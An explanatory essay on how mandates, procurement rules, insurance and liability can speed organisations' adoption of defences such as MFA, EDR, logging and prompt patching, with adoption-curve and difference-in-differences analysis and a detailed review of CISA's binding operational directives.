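# Using mandates, procurement rules, insurance and liability to speed the adoption of security measures

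## Why security measures spread slowly and what can hurry them

Organisations often take years to adopt a known defence against computer attacks, meaning to put it into working use. The adoption lag of a defence is the time from when it becomes available until most of those who need it have adopted it. A lever is any outside pressure that makes organisations adopt a defence sooner, such as an order, a condition of sale, a contract term, an insurance condition or a legal duty.

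Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, has spread slowly. Suppliers have sold it for decades, yet the UK Government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that only 47% of businesses and 38% of charities had it, up from 40% and 35% in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*. By comparison, 77% of businesses in the earlier survey had up-to-date malware protection and 73% had a password policy. These figures are self-reported and don't show how many of an organisation's accounts each control covers.

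### Four defences

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone app. It stops an intruder who has only the password. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) measured its effect on business accounts in Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions by hand, and the researchers extrapolated from the confirmed break-ins to all the accounts. They estimated that attackers took over 1.0071% of accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a 99.22% lower risk.

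Part of that gap may be a selection effect, because organisations that switch on MFA are probably more careful in other ways too. The researchers, all Microsoft employees, compared existing accounts and did not assign MFA at random. Selection is less likely to explain the result of their second test. From a sample of 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, they picked out 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had tried the password. MFA stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's own app in just under 1%.

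Most of the remaining attacks rely on tricking the user. An attacker can set up a fake login page, wait for the user to type in the code, and pass it to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant MFA blocks this attack because the user's device produces a proof that works only for the real site's address. The *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), a list of basic protections for critical infrastructure from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), rank phishing-resistant MFA first, phone apps second and text messages last.

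Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records activity on computers and servers, flags attacks and can block them. Traditional antivirus software looks for patterns from known malicious files, so it can miss a program that rewrites itself with every copy. EDR monitors behaviour. If a word processor opens a command window and starts encrypting files, EDR can raise an alarm and stop the process. In *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Young (2021) described EDR as continuous monitoring combined with automated, rule-based response. The threats Young named were self-altering malware, phishing and advanced persistent threats, which are patient, well-resourced intruders. Young also told agencies to fund and staff EDR for its whole life, which is sensible because alarms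 are of little use unless someone reads them.

Event logging records what happens on a system, such as who logged in and from where, which programs ran, and what the firewall let through. Logs let defenders notice an intrusion and work out afterwards how far it went, though they don't block anything themselves. They matter most against intruders who "live off the land", using the administration tools already on a machine and so leaving no foreign program for antivirus software to find. Guidance from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, uses such intruders as its case study because they are so hard to detect. CISA (2024), a partner in that guidance, said good logging can help reveal compromised accounts, devices and networks, among other things. Intruders will delete logs if they can, so CISA's goals call for central storage, restricted access and an alert whenever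 someone disables an important log.

Prompt patching, which means installing a software maker's fix for a flaw soon after its release, shuts out attackers who rely on that flaw. The release also helps attackers, who can study the patch to work out what it repairs. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) noted that this was a common source of attacks. Defenders are slow to patch even the flaws that attackers are already known to be using. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reported a median of 87 days for these flaws.

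These defences are ordinary products and routines, but they are expensive. CISA estimates that MFA, log collection and malware detection on endpoints (the nearest item on its list to EDR) each cost 5% to 15% of an annual security budget and take four to eight months to put in place. It estimates that patching costs more than 15% and takes close to a year or longer. At the low end of these estimates, an organisation starting from nothing would spend over 30% of its annual security budget on the four. The ranges are broad and apply more to office systems than to industrial ones, but they help explain why a manager might wait.

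### Why organisations wait

Organizations delay security measures because they must pay now to prevent a loss that may never happen. After the SolarWinds intrusion, the White House budget office required US federal agencies to keep event logs. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) describes how the data became expensive to store and required new tools to understand. Nobody can compare such costs with a reliable estimate of the losses avoided, because victims keep quiet. Moore's *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, a 2010 survey of the field, points out that banks hide fraud losses to avoid scaring customers, while security vendors exaggerate. In 2009 AT&T's chief security officer told the US Congress that cyber criminals made over $1 trillion a year in profit, a sum larger than the whole IT industry. Moore thought this was probably an extreme overestimate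 but could not offer a true figure. Some delay is also rational. Moore argued that some insecurity is optimal, because past a certain point more protection costs more than it saves.

That argument assumes that whoever makes the trade-off also bears the loss, which is often untrue. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives the example of disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible, and the banks there grew careless and then suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks spent less on security but had much less fraud. This comparison covers only a few countries and is not an experiment, but it suggests that who pays for failure can matter more than how much anyone spends. The same problem arises between strangers. Anderson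 cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might happily pay $100 to protect the machine from attack but would hardly pay $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon.

Buyers also have trouble telling good security from bad. Anderson and Moore explained this with the economist George Akerlof's used-car market, in which 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale and only the sellers know which is which. No owner of a good car will sell at the average price of $1,500, so the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers are in much the same position, and sometimes the vendor does not know how secure the product is either. A supplier who spends more on security therefore cannot easily charge for it. Some technologies also spread slowly because they do little until many others have them, which is why secure versions of the internet's addressing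 and routing protocols stalled. This explains less about the four defences here, since a firm that patches its servers benefits at once, whatever other firms do.

Other organisations want to act but cannot. Manufacturers designed much industrial equipment to be reliable and available, with little thought of attack, and patching it may be impossible or may endanger a running plant. In such cases CISA advises isolating or monitoring the equipment. Small and medium-sized organisations often lack money, staff and expertise, and CISA reports that they have fallen behind larger utilities and agencies in adopting its goals. Whether an organisation is unwilling or unable to act is probably the most important distinction among the causes of delay for anyone choosing how to speed adoption. A penalty can persuade a firm that has been letting others bear its losses, but it does not provide an engineer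 to a rural water utility that lacks one.

### Who binds whom

Governments have tried advice, including CISA's voluntary goals, but more than three years after the first edition in 2022, the agency still found that many organisations lacked basics such as MFA and routine backups. Levers such as mandates, procurement rules, insurance and liability add a consequence for refusing. The easiest way to tell them apart is by who can bind whom and what happens to those who refuse.

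| Lever | Who binds whom | What refusal can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order to agencies | A government binds its own agencies | Scrutiny from the centre, and trouble over budgets and careers |
| Certification gate | A buyer binds its suppliers | The contract |
| Contract standard | A card network binds its merchants, usually through their banks | Fines or higher fees, and in the end the ability to take cards |
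| Platform requirement | A platform binds its users | Access to the account or service |
| Insurance condition | An insurer binds its customers | Cover, a higher premium or a rejected claim |
| Legal duty | The law binds everyone in its scope | Regulators' penalties, lawsuits or a ban on sale |

The reach of each lever depends on the relationship between the organization using it and those it is meant to influence. Young's memorandum, for example, instructed federal agencies to adopt endpoint detection and response (EDR), but it left out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. A buyer cannot use procurement rules to influence firms that do not want its business. Laws can reach much further, though passing them usually takes a longer political fight.

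Some of the most effective pressure comes from intermediaries. Moore described how the US Congress first looked to internet providers to stop internet gambling, then in 2006 gave that duty to payment processors instead. This worked better than pursuing each site would have, because the sites could not operate without card payments. Card networks and large software platforms hold a similar position in security, since a few firms deal with millions of others and can set terms for all of them. A platform can also turn on a control for its customers, which helps those with no security staff in a way that a fine cannot.

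Levers also differ in whether they act before or after something goes wrong. Rules prescribe safeguards in advance, while liability lets the firm choose its safeguards and makes it pay for any harm that results. Moore drew on legal scholars who found that the two work best together. They also found that rules work poorly when the regulator lacks information about the harm or is unsure what minimum standard to set, and that liability works poorly when those at fault often escape it or cannot pay in full. In 2010, Moore judged that cybersecurity met all of these conditions and called security driven by compliance "at best a qualified failure". That verdict was on rules about process, such as having a written security programme. It may not apply to a requirement to run one particular control on every account, which is easier to check.

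### Why the date matters

Rapid progress in AI weakens the case for policy tools that take years to work, because a defence adopted after attackers gain the capability it guards against gives no protection in the meantime. If attacks stayed the same, these tools would still be worth having, since a defence adopted in five years would protect everyone from then on.

Suppose attackers will gain a new capability in 12 months, but an organisation needs 30 months to get the matching defence working. The organisation is then exposed for 18 months. A rule that shortens adoption by a year would cut the exposure to six months, but if the rule takes a year to write and organisations wait for it before they start, that gain is lost. When organisations comply therefore matters as much as how many eventually do. The time available for patching is already shrinking fast, according to Symantec's Dick O'Brien,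 quoted in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026).

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that restricting AI systems to gain time gets harder as training costs fall within reach of smaller and smaller actors. It adds that restrictions can fail and that they block good uses along with bad ones. Society then also has to adapt to capabilities already in circulation, by preventing harmful use, blocking the harm or limiting the damage. According to the paper, some of this adaptation will probably happen by default, but not enough without deliberate action, foresight and considerable investment.

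An AI takeoff would set the tightest deadline for adopting security measures. During a takeoff, AI systems would go from roughly matching people at most intellectual work to far surpassing them, with AI doing much of the research behind the improvement. Forecasts of its length range from months to decades.

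## Setting a target and measuring whether a lever worked

A good test of a security target is whether two inspectors would agree on whether an organisation had met it. "Has MFA" fails this test. A firm can truthfully say it has MFA if it offers login codes to staff who want them, or requires codes for email but not for the accounts that run its servers. "Every administrator login requires phishing-resistant MFA" leaves much less room for disagreement, because one administrator who can log in with only a password proves it false.

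A full target also fixes who must comply, by what date, and which measurement will settle the matter. An invented target for water utilities might look like this:

| Part of the target | Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Control | MFA | Phishing-resistant MFA, compulsory at every login |
| Systems | Important systems | Every administrator account, including contractors' |
| Organisations | Critical infrastructure | Water utilities serving more than 10,000 people |
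| Date | As soon as practicable | 31 December 2027 |
| Measurement | Annual questionnaire | A copy of the login settings, plus an attempt to log in with only a password |

US federal agencies already report in roughly this form. Under CISA's *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024), each agency counts the systems that "enforce (not optional)" phishing-resistant MFA. It separately counts the systems that accept codes or prompts a fake site could capture, and those that still let people in with just a password. An agency may call a system MFA-enabled only if every application in it is MFA-enabled.

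A compliance percentage is only reliable if the agency knows how many devices it has. An agency that has forgotten about a server will leave it out of both the number of compliant devices and the total, and may report 100%. CISA therefore compares each agency's own tally of its devices with the number found by the sensors of a federal monitoring programme, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation. The programme's data can also be wrong. When GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked agencies about the programme, officials at four said it helped to automate their reporting, but officials at seven others said they had to correct bad data by hand.

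Testing a control directly is more convincing but costs more, so a regulator may test only some organisations. *Disciplining Digital Risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Central Bank did this in its 2024 cyber stress test. All 109 banks answered a 395-item questionnaire about themselves. Supervisors examined 28 of them more closely, with on-site reviews and a live exercise in which each bank had to restore critical systems from backups.

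### Four parts of the delay

When organisations wait for a rule before they act, the adoption lag has four parts: officials decide on the rule, organisations get notice before it takes effect, they do the work, and someone checks the result. Suppose these take 12, 6, 18 and 6 months, or 42 in total. A subsidy that halved the working time would save nine months. Using an existing power instead of passing a new law might save most of the 12 months spent deciding.

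The notice period before a rule takes effect can overlap with the time organisations need to prepare. California's governor signed the first US law on notifying customers of data breaches in September 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. Firms had nine months to prepare, but those that waited for the law to take effect lost that time. Long notice therefore adds little delay if organisations use it to prepare, but a rule-maker can't count on them doing so.

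Checking a control doesn't itself protect anyone, but only checking shows whether the control is working, and an organisation that fails has to do more work. Continuous reporting can make checking much quicker. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes a June 2026 CISA directive on fixing software flaws. Agencies report automatically through a dashboard, and those that can't must file by hand every two weeks. Under the directive, the clock starts when CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers have exploited or when the agency records it on its own equipment, whichever comes first.

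### The adoption curve

The share of organisations using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as few are left to adopt it. The classic study of this pattern, *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), fitted curves to American farmers' use of hybrid seed and summarised the differences between areas in three numbers: when adoption began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. Griliches (1960) pointed to the same shape in farm machinery and in doctors' use of new drugs.

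The curve Griliches used is the logistic:

A(t) = C / (1 + e^(-k(t - t0)))

Here A(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, and C is the adoption ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The number k sets the steepness of the curve, and t0 is the time when adoption reaches half of C.

Adoption reaches 10% of the ceiling when the denominator, 1 + e^(-k(t - t0)), equals 10, which happens at t = t0 - (ln 9)/k. It reaches 90% at t = t0 + (ln 9)/k. The climb from 10% to 90% therefore takes 2(ln 9)/k, or about 4.39/k. That is about ten years if k is 0.44 per year and about two years if k is 2.2 per year.

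Two-factor authentication among UK businesses rose from 40% to 47% in about a year. If every business will adopt it eventually, those figures imply a k of about 0.29 and a climb of about 15 years. If adoption will level off at 80%, they imply a k of about 0.35 and a climb of 12 years. Two self-reported surveys are weak evidence for either estimate. The ceiling is especially hard to estimate early on. Projecting it from a fast first year is mostly guesswork, because the early part of the curve looks much the same whether adoption will stop at 50% or 100%.

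A lever can make adoption start earlier, climb more steeply or level off higher. The invented figures in the table below show why the difference matters to someone with a deadline. Without a lever, the ceiling is 80% and k is 0.44. Stokey (2018) notes that Griliches dated the start of adoption at 10% penetration. Similarly, each curve in the table starts at 10% of its own ceiling. The start is today in every row except the second, where it was a year ago.

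| Change | Adoption after 3 years | Adoption after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| No lever | 24% | 72% |
| Start one year earlier | 31% | 75% |
| Steepness doubled | 49% | 80% |
| Ceiling raised to 95% | 28% | 86% |

With these numbers, doubling the steepness helps most by year three and raising the ceiling helps most by year ten. Other numbers could change the order, but a higher ceiling generally helps late, because it matters most once the willing organisations have adopted. It may still be worthwhile if attackers seek out the organisations that haven't. Real rules can also distort the S-curve, since many organisations may act just before a deadline. In that case it is better to track the number of adopters than to rely on a fitted curve.

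### Separating the lever from the trend

Adoption usually rises even without a lever, so a rise after a new rule is weak evidence that the rule caused it. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in adoption among organisations that must follow the rule with the change among similar organisations that don't have to. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular design for studies that can't run a true experiment.

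In an invented example, the share of organisations with a control rises from 60% to 90% among those bound by a rule, and from 50% to 65% among comparable organisations that are not bound. The rule's estimated effect is the 30-point rise in the first group minus the 15-point rise in the second, or 15 points. Looking only at the bound group would put the effect at 30 points. Comparing the two groups only at the end would put it at 25 points, although 10 of those were there before the rule.

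The method assumes that, without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) illustrates it with Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which only some states expanded. The assumption there is that insurance coverage would have changed equally, on average, in both groups of states if none had expanded the programme. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they usually check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Similar earlier trends support the assumption but don't prove it.

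The S-curve makes this assumption less reliable for security controls, because groups at different heights on the curve climb at different speeds even if they are otherwise alike. If the bound group had started at 90%, for example, adding the unbound group's 15 points would predict an impossible 105%. In the example above, the difference is small. If both groups had followed logistic curves with the same steepness and a ceiling of 100%, the bound group would have reached about 74% without the rule instead of 75%, and the effect would be 16 points. It is safest to choose a comparison group that starts at about the same level as the bound group.

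When a rule starts at different times in different places, firms it doesn't yet cover can also serve as a comparison group. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) sets out a version of the parallel trends assumption that covers only places that eventually adopt the policy. A firm that a rule will cover next year is probably more like a firm covered this year than like one the rule will never cover.

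### A test on California's breach law

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, Murciano-Goroff (2019) applied the method to California's 2002 law, which required companies to tell their Californian customers when someone had gained unauthorised access to personal data. The law raised the cost of a breach without requiring any particular safeguard, so firms might be expected to keep their software more up to date.

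Murciano-Goroff measured the age of firms' server software from outside the firms, using the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages. A website's server usually sends the name and version of its software to every visitor, and the archive had saved this information. Murciano-Goroff matched each version to its release date to calculate the software's age in months. In about 10% of the observations, the version number was hidden. To see how much this mattered, Murciano-Goroff ran the analysis twice, assuming first that those firms had the newest version and then that their software was of average age.

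The law also covered out-of-state firms with Californian customers, so it could have applied to some firms in the comparison group. Murciano-Goroff therefore used businesses with mostly local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, and dropped the states bordering California. The main analysis covered roughly 14,000 to 15,000 websites running Apache, then the most common server software. Before the law, the age of their server software followed similar trends inside and outside California.

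The law made Californian firms' software 1.8% to 2.8% newer, or roughly ten to fifteen days, given an average age of around 19 months. Larger firms responded more. Websites running Microsoft's server software showed no detectable effect, but those servers displayed only their major version, so the test would have missed small security updates.

The result suggests that a duty to disclose breaches did little to speed up routine updating. I would not treat it as precise, though, because only California had passed such a law, and anything else that changed there at the time could look like an effect of the law.

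### What spoils such estimates

Selection effects are a common problem, particularly where organisations choose whether to join a scheme. Comparing changes over time removes a fixed gap between careful and careless firms, but not a gap that was already widening. Choosing a group by its past performance creates a related problem. Abidi and colleagues found that after the European Central Bank announced its stress test, "laggard" banks, which had spent less on security in 2020 and 2021 than a statistical model predicted, raised their security spending by about 81% relative to other banks. Some had probably had two years of unusually low spending and would have spent more afterwards anyway. Spending in the two groups had moved in parallel before the announcement, which supports the comparison but doesn't rule out a rebound. Higher spending also doesn't show that any control is in use and working.

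Self-reported answers distort the estimate less if everyone exaggerates by a constant amount, because the exaggeration cancels out in the comparison. But a rule can give the organisations it covers a new reason to exaggerate. If 10% of them start claiming a control they lack, the estimated effect grows by 10 percentage points even though their security hasn't improved.

By contrast, spillover usually makes the comparison understate the rule's effect, because firms the rule doesn't cover may copy those it does, or share a supplier that upgrades all its customers at once. In the bank study, every bank faced the stress test, so the 81% measures only how much more the laggards responded than the others did.

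Organisations may comply with a rule during its notice period, which makes it harder to separate "before" from "after". The banks filled in their 2022 returns in early 2023, some before the 9 March announcement and some after. Abidi and colleagues excluded that year's data. An evaluator who treats the notice period as "before" will include early compliance in the baseline and underestimate the rule's effect.

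Rules also tend to follow scares, which prompt people to act even without a rule. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size and industry. It counted how many of five basic security functions, such as detection and recovery, each organisation had products for. Between 2018 and 2022, the average rose from 1.54 to 2.42 among the victims and from 1.51 to 1.93 among the rest. The victims' average rose by nearly half a function more, although the comparison involved no new rule. If a regulator had responded to the attacks with a rule that applied only to the victims, anyone making the same comparison would have attributed that extra rise to the rule.

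A scare biases a comparison between two groups much less if it reaches both equally. In July 2002, about two months before California's governor signed the breach law, news of a serious flaw in Apache led many firms across the country to update their servers. In a simple before-and-after comparison, those updates could have looked like an effect of the law. Murciano-Goroff avoided this by starting the analysis after the flaw became public and comparing Californian firms with others that had heard the same news.

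## Ordering government agencies to act: CISA's binding directives

A government can usually bind its own agencies faster than it can bind anyone else, because it doesn't need a new law or a supplier's consent. The main US tool is the binding operational directive (BOD), a compulsory security order from the Department of Homeland Security to federal civilian agencies. CISA writes the directives and follows up on them. The best-known ones set how many days agencies have to patch a software flaw. Since 2015, the limit has fallen from 30 days to as few as three.

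### Compulsory, but without a penalty

Federal law authorises the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue directives that carry out the security policies of the White House budget office, and a separate provision requires agencies to comply. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the latest patching order, cites both provisions. Directives do not cover national security systems or certain systems of the intelligence agencies and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. They also do not bind Congress, the courts, state governments or private firms, though CISA encourages everyone to follow them.

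According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, BOD 26-04 covers systems that another organisation runs on an agency's behalf, but it binds the contractor only if the contract requires compliance. Agencies therefore have to review their contracts and may need to renegotiate some. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for government use, has told providers to adopt matching rules.

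CISA tracks compliance partly by scanning agencies' systems from the internet, which needs little cooperation from the agency. But a scanner can only check the addresses it has. Under BOD 26-04, agencies must keep CISA's scanning access open and, as CISA (2026) announced, attest every quarter to the internet addresses and domain names they expose. For systems inside the network, CISA relies on agencies' own reports and on the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation programme. GAO's *DHS Priority Recommendations*, from July 2026, noted that some agencies had not fully implemented the programme 14 years after it began.

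An agency that misses a directive's deadline faces no fine. BOD 22-01, the 2021 patching order, required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that were late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA can remind, question and help an agency, but it can't take over the agency's systems or cut its budget.

For urgent threats, CISA can issue a faster kind of order called an emergency directive. On 19 January 2024, it ordered agencies to protect themselves at once against two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that staff use to log in from outside the office. On 1 February, it ordered them to disconnect the product. The trade site webhosting.today (2026) reports that attackers compromised about 2,200 devices worldwide before the fixes took hold, and that they got into CISA itself through the same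 flaws. Disconnecting a product is drastic, but agencies can do it even when no reliable patch exists.

### From 30 days to three

| Directive | Flaws it covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01 (2015) | Critical flaws on internet-facing systems | 30 days |
| BOD 19-02 (2019) | Critical flaws on internet-facing systems | 15 days |
| BOD 22-01 (2021) | Flaws in the KEV catalog, on any covered system | Usually 14 days, or six months for older flaws |
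| BOD 26-04 (2026) | All flaws, sorted by four criteria | 3, 14 or 60 days, or until the next major upgrade |

BOD 15-01 and BOD 19-02 ranked flaws by severity, which measures how much damage an attacker could do with a flaw. Severity proved a poor guide to what to fix first, because attackers never use most flaws, including many severe ones. BOD 22-01 instead created the KEV catalog, CISA's public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and required agencies to fix every flaw on it.

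BOD 22-01 was also a standing order, so each time CISA added a flaw to the catalog, agencies had to fix it by a set date without anyone drafting another directive. This removed most of the time officials would otherwise spend deciding on a rule, which probably matters as much as the deadline itself. CISA could also set a shorter deadline for a dangerous flaw. In early February 2026, it gave agencies four days to patch a flaw in SolarWinds Web Help Desk, a support-ticket tool, and two weeks later it gave them three days to patch another flaw, as The Record reported.

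### How BOD 26-04 sorts flaws

BOD 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, replaced both BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01. It sets the deadline for each flaw on each machine by four yes-or-no questions:

- Can someone reach the machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

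CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw. Each agency has to answer the first question itself, so it needs an up-to-date list of which of its machines can be reached from the internet.

Four yes-or-no answers make 16 combinations. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tools for finding flaws, describes how the directive's table assigns them:

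| Time allowed | A combination that gets it |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | In the KEV catalog and gives total control |
| 3 days | Not in the catalog, but internet-facing, automatable and gives total control |
| 14 days | In the catalog, but internal, not automatable and gives partial control |
| 60 days | Not in the catalog, internal, automatable and gives partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four criteria |

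Suppose the software behind an agency's public web portal has a flaw. Anyone on the internet can reach the portal, criminals are already exploiting the flaw, a script can carry out the whole attack, and the attacker gains full control of the server. Because all four conditions are met, the agency has three days to patch the flaw and must also look for signs of a break-in. A second flaw is also in the catalog, but it affects an internal server, has to be exploited by hand and exposes only some of the data. The agency has 14 days to patch that one. BOD 22-01 would normally have given it 14 days for both.

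Published accounts differ on one of the 16 combinations. Chris Butera, the CISA official who presented the directive, told reporters that the three-day limit applies to flaws meeting three or more of the criteria, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Tenable's version also applies the limit to one type of flaw that meets only two. Such a flaw is catalogued and allows total control of a machine, but the machine is internal and attackers can't automate the attack.

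The check for intruders is needed because patching a flaw doesn't remove anyone who has already used it to get in. CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, sets a timetable that starts when a flaw enters the catalog. Within two hours, an agency should decide whether the flaw qualifies. During the first day it should copy the machine's memory, since switching the machine off would destroy that evidence, and then patch. It should analyse the evidence on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third.

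CISA argues that agencies can manage this because few flaws fall in the three-day tier. At one large agency it analysed, 1% of flaws did, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. That agency may not be typical, and 1% can still be a lot of work because the figure counts each flaw on each machine separately. An agency with 500,000 open instances would have 5,000 to fix in three days.

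Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* raised the same doubt about agencies with little money and few specialists. Lawyers at Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the three-day limit assumes a patch exists. Butera answered that CISA had discussed the limit with some agencies beforehand and had chosen three days over 24 hours because agencies could meet it. The timelines apply from 7 December 2026, so it is not yet known whether agencies can meet them.

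### What the patching orders achieved

After BOD 15-01 set a 30-day limit for patching critical flaws on internet-facing systems, officials reported that agencies' average time to patch one fell from 149 days to 20. The officials were reporting on their own department's order, and there was no comparison group. But the order probably caused much of the drop, because it is hard to think of a background trend that would have cut patching times so sharply.

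In 2023, CISA reported that agencies under BOD 22-01 fixed flaws in the KEV catalog an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing machines. This comparison doesn't isolate the directive's effect, because CISA adds flaws to the catalog only if attackers are using them and agencies can act on them, usually by installing a patch. Such flaws also tend to be in popular products and in the news, and security teams would have hurried to fix many of them even without the catalog.

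A second set of CISA figures compares organisations instead of flaws. The number of catalogued flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, which had to follow BOD 22-01, and by 31% at local governments and infrastructure firms, which did not have to. For every 100 such flaws at the start, 28 would remain at the agencies and 69 at the others. If the agencies would have improved only as much as the others without the order, its estimated effect is a further reduction of 1 - 0.28/0.69, or about 59%.

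This is a form of difference-in-differences, but it assumes that both groups would have improved by the same proportion without the order, which is doubtful for several reasons. Federal agencies were under other pressure to improve their security then, including White House orders that followed the SolarWinds intrusion, and this pressure probably accounts for some of the 59%. Their starting level and earlier trend may also have differed from the other group's. The local governments and firms had presumably signed up for CISA's scanning, since CISA would otherwise have had no way to see their flaws, and volunteers are likely to be more careful than average. The order probably affected them too, since they could read the KEV catalog and CISA was urging them to use it. These errors bias the estimate in different directions, and the published totals aren't enough to work out which is larger.

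Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning them from the internet, studied a much wider group in 2024. The median time to fix a flaw in the KEV catalog was 174 days, against 621 days for other flaws. This comparison has the same weakness as CISA's figures of nine and 36 days, because people would rush to fix the flaws in the catalog anyway.

Bitsight's comparison of agencies with other organisations is more useful, because it measures both groups against the same list of flaws. Agencies were 63% more likely to fix a listed flaw by CISA's deadline, which most organisations in the study had no obligation to meet. Over 60% of all fixes came late. If other organisations were on time in just under 40% of cases, a rate 63% higher would be about 65%. Agencies therefore probably still missed the deadline about a third of the time or more, although they were legally required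 to meet it.

A better study would combine the two comparisons by measuring how much faster agencies fix listed flaws than unlisted ones, then subtracting the same gap at organisations outside government. This would remove the effect of publicity, as long as it speeds up fixes about equally in both groups. Comparing the weeks before and after each listing would also help, since news of attacks often comes some days before CISA acts.

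### The cloud-settings order

In December 2024, CISA issued BOD 25-01, which required agencies to adopt a list of security settings for their cloud business applications, such as email and document sharing, by June 2025. The settings made MFA compulsory and blocked outdated login methods, which attackers favor because these methods often require only a password.

The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, published the results in September 2026. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that 88 of 102 agencies had missed the deadline and that 78 were still not fully compliant in February 2026. The inspector general concluded that compliance "had not improved", although ten more agencies were fully compliant than the previous June. At that rate, the rest would need more than five years to comply.

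The inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. That may well be part of the reason, but it can't explain why the patching orders did better, because CISA couldn't punish late patching either.

### Why patching went better

Some of the contrast comes from how each order was measured. The figures on patching are mostly averages and comparisons, in which an agency gets credit for every flaw it fixes. The inspector general counted an agency as compliant only if it had put every mandatory setting in place, which is a very strict test. If an order had 50 settings and each agency had a 97% chance of getting any one of them right, independently of the others, only about 22% of agencies (0.97^50) would get all 50 right. The actual share in February 2026 was 24 out of 102, or 24%.

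So the audit is consistent with agencies having done nearly all the work, or with many of them having done very little. The missing settings included MFA, the most important one. Counting the settings in place at each agency, weighted by the number of accounts they protect, would show which is true. The patching orders would also look bad under an all-or-nothing test, since an agency with thousands of machines will nearly always have at least one late patch.

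There are probably real differences too. CISA can often spot an outdated program on a public web server by scanning it, even if the agency hasn't reported it. Settings inside a cloud account are harder to see from outside, so CISA depends much more on the agency to assess them and report the results.

Changing a setting can also upset more people than installing a patch, since staff don't notice most patches. Blocking outdated login methods can cut off an old scanner or automated process that can't log in any other way, and compulsory MFA changes how every employee logs in. Someone has to find the affected systems, replace equipment and answer complaints.

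Urgency and practice may also have helped. CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalog when attackers are known to be using it, whereas a list of recommended settings isn't tied to a particular attack. Agencies had also been patching to CISA's deadlines for almost a decade when BOD 25-01 came out, and had built routines for doing so.

This evidence comes from a single order about settings, so it doesn't show that configuration orders fail in general. BOD 18-01, issued in 2017, required agencies to adopt email authentication and encrypted web connections. Anyone can check those from outside, so if visibility is what matters, such an order should do better than BOD 25-01 did. Drafters of a new configuration order could likewise choose settings that CISA can read automatically and set a separate date for each, with MFA first.

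### When the deadline is a matter of days

On 30 June 2024 the makers of GeoServer, a mapping program, disclosed a severe flaw. Attackers used it to get into a server at a US federal agency on 11 July. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 15 July, and the attackers had compromised a second server by 24 July, according to DHInsights.

The first break-in came four days before the catalog listing, so no deadline counted from that date could have prevented it. The second came nine days after the listing. An agency working to a 14-day limit would have had until 29 July and could have lost both servers without being late. A three-day limit would have expired on 18 July, in time to protect the second server if the agency had met it. The agency also failed to read security alerts. CISA, which helped to clean up, published the case as a lesson for others and recommended that agencies improve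 their logging and practise their response plans.

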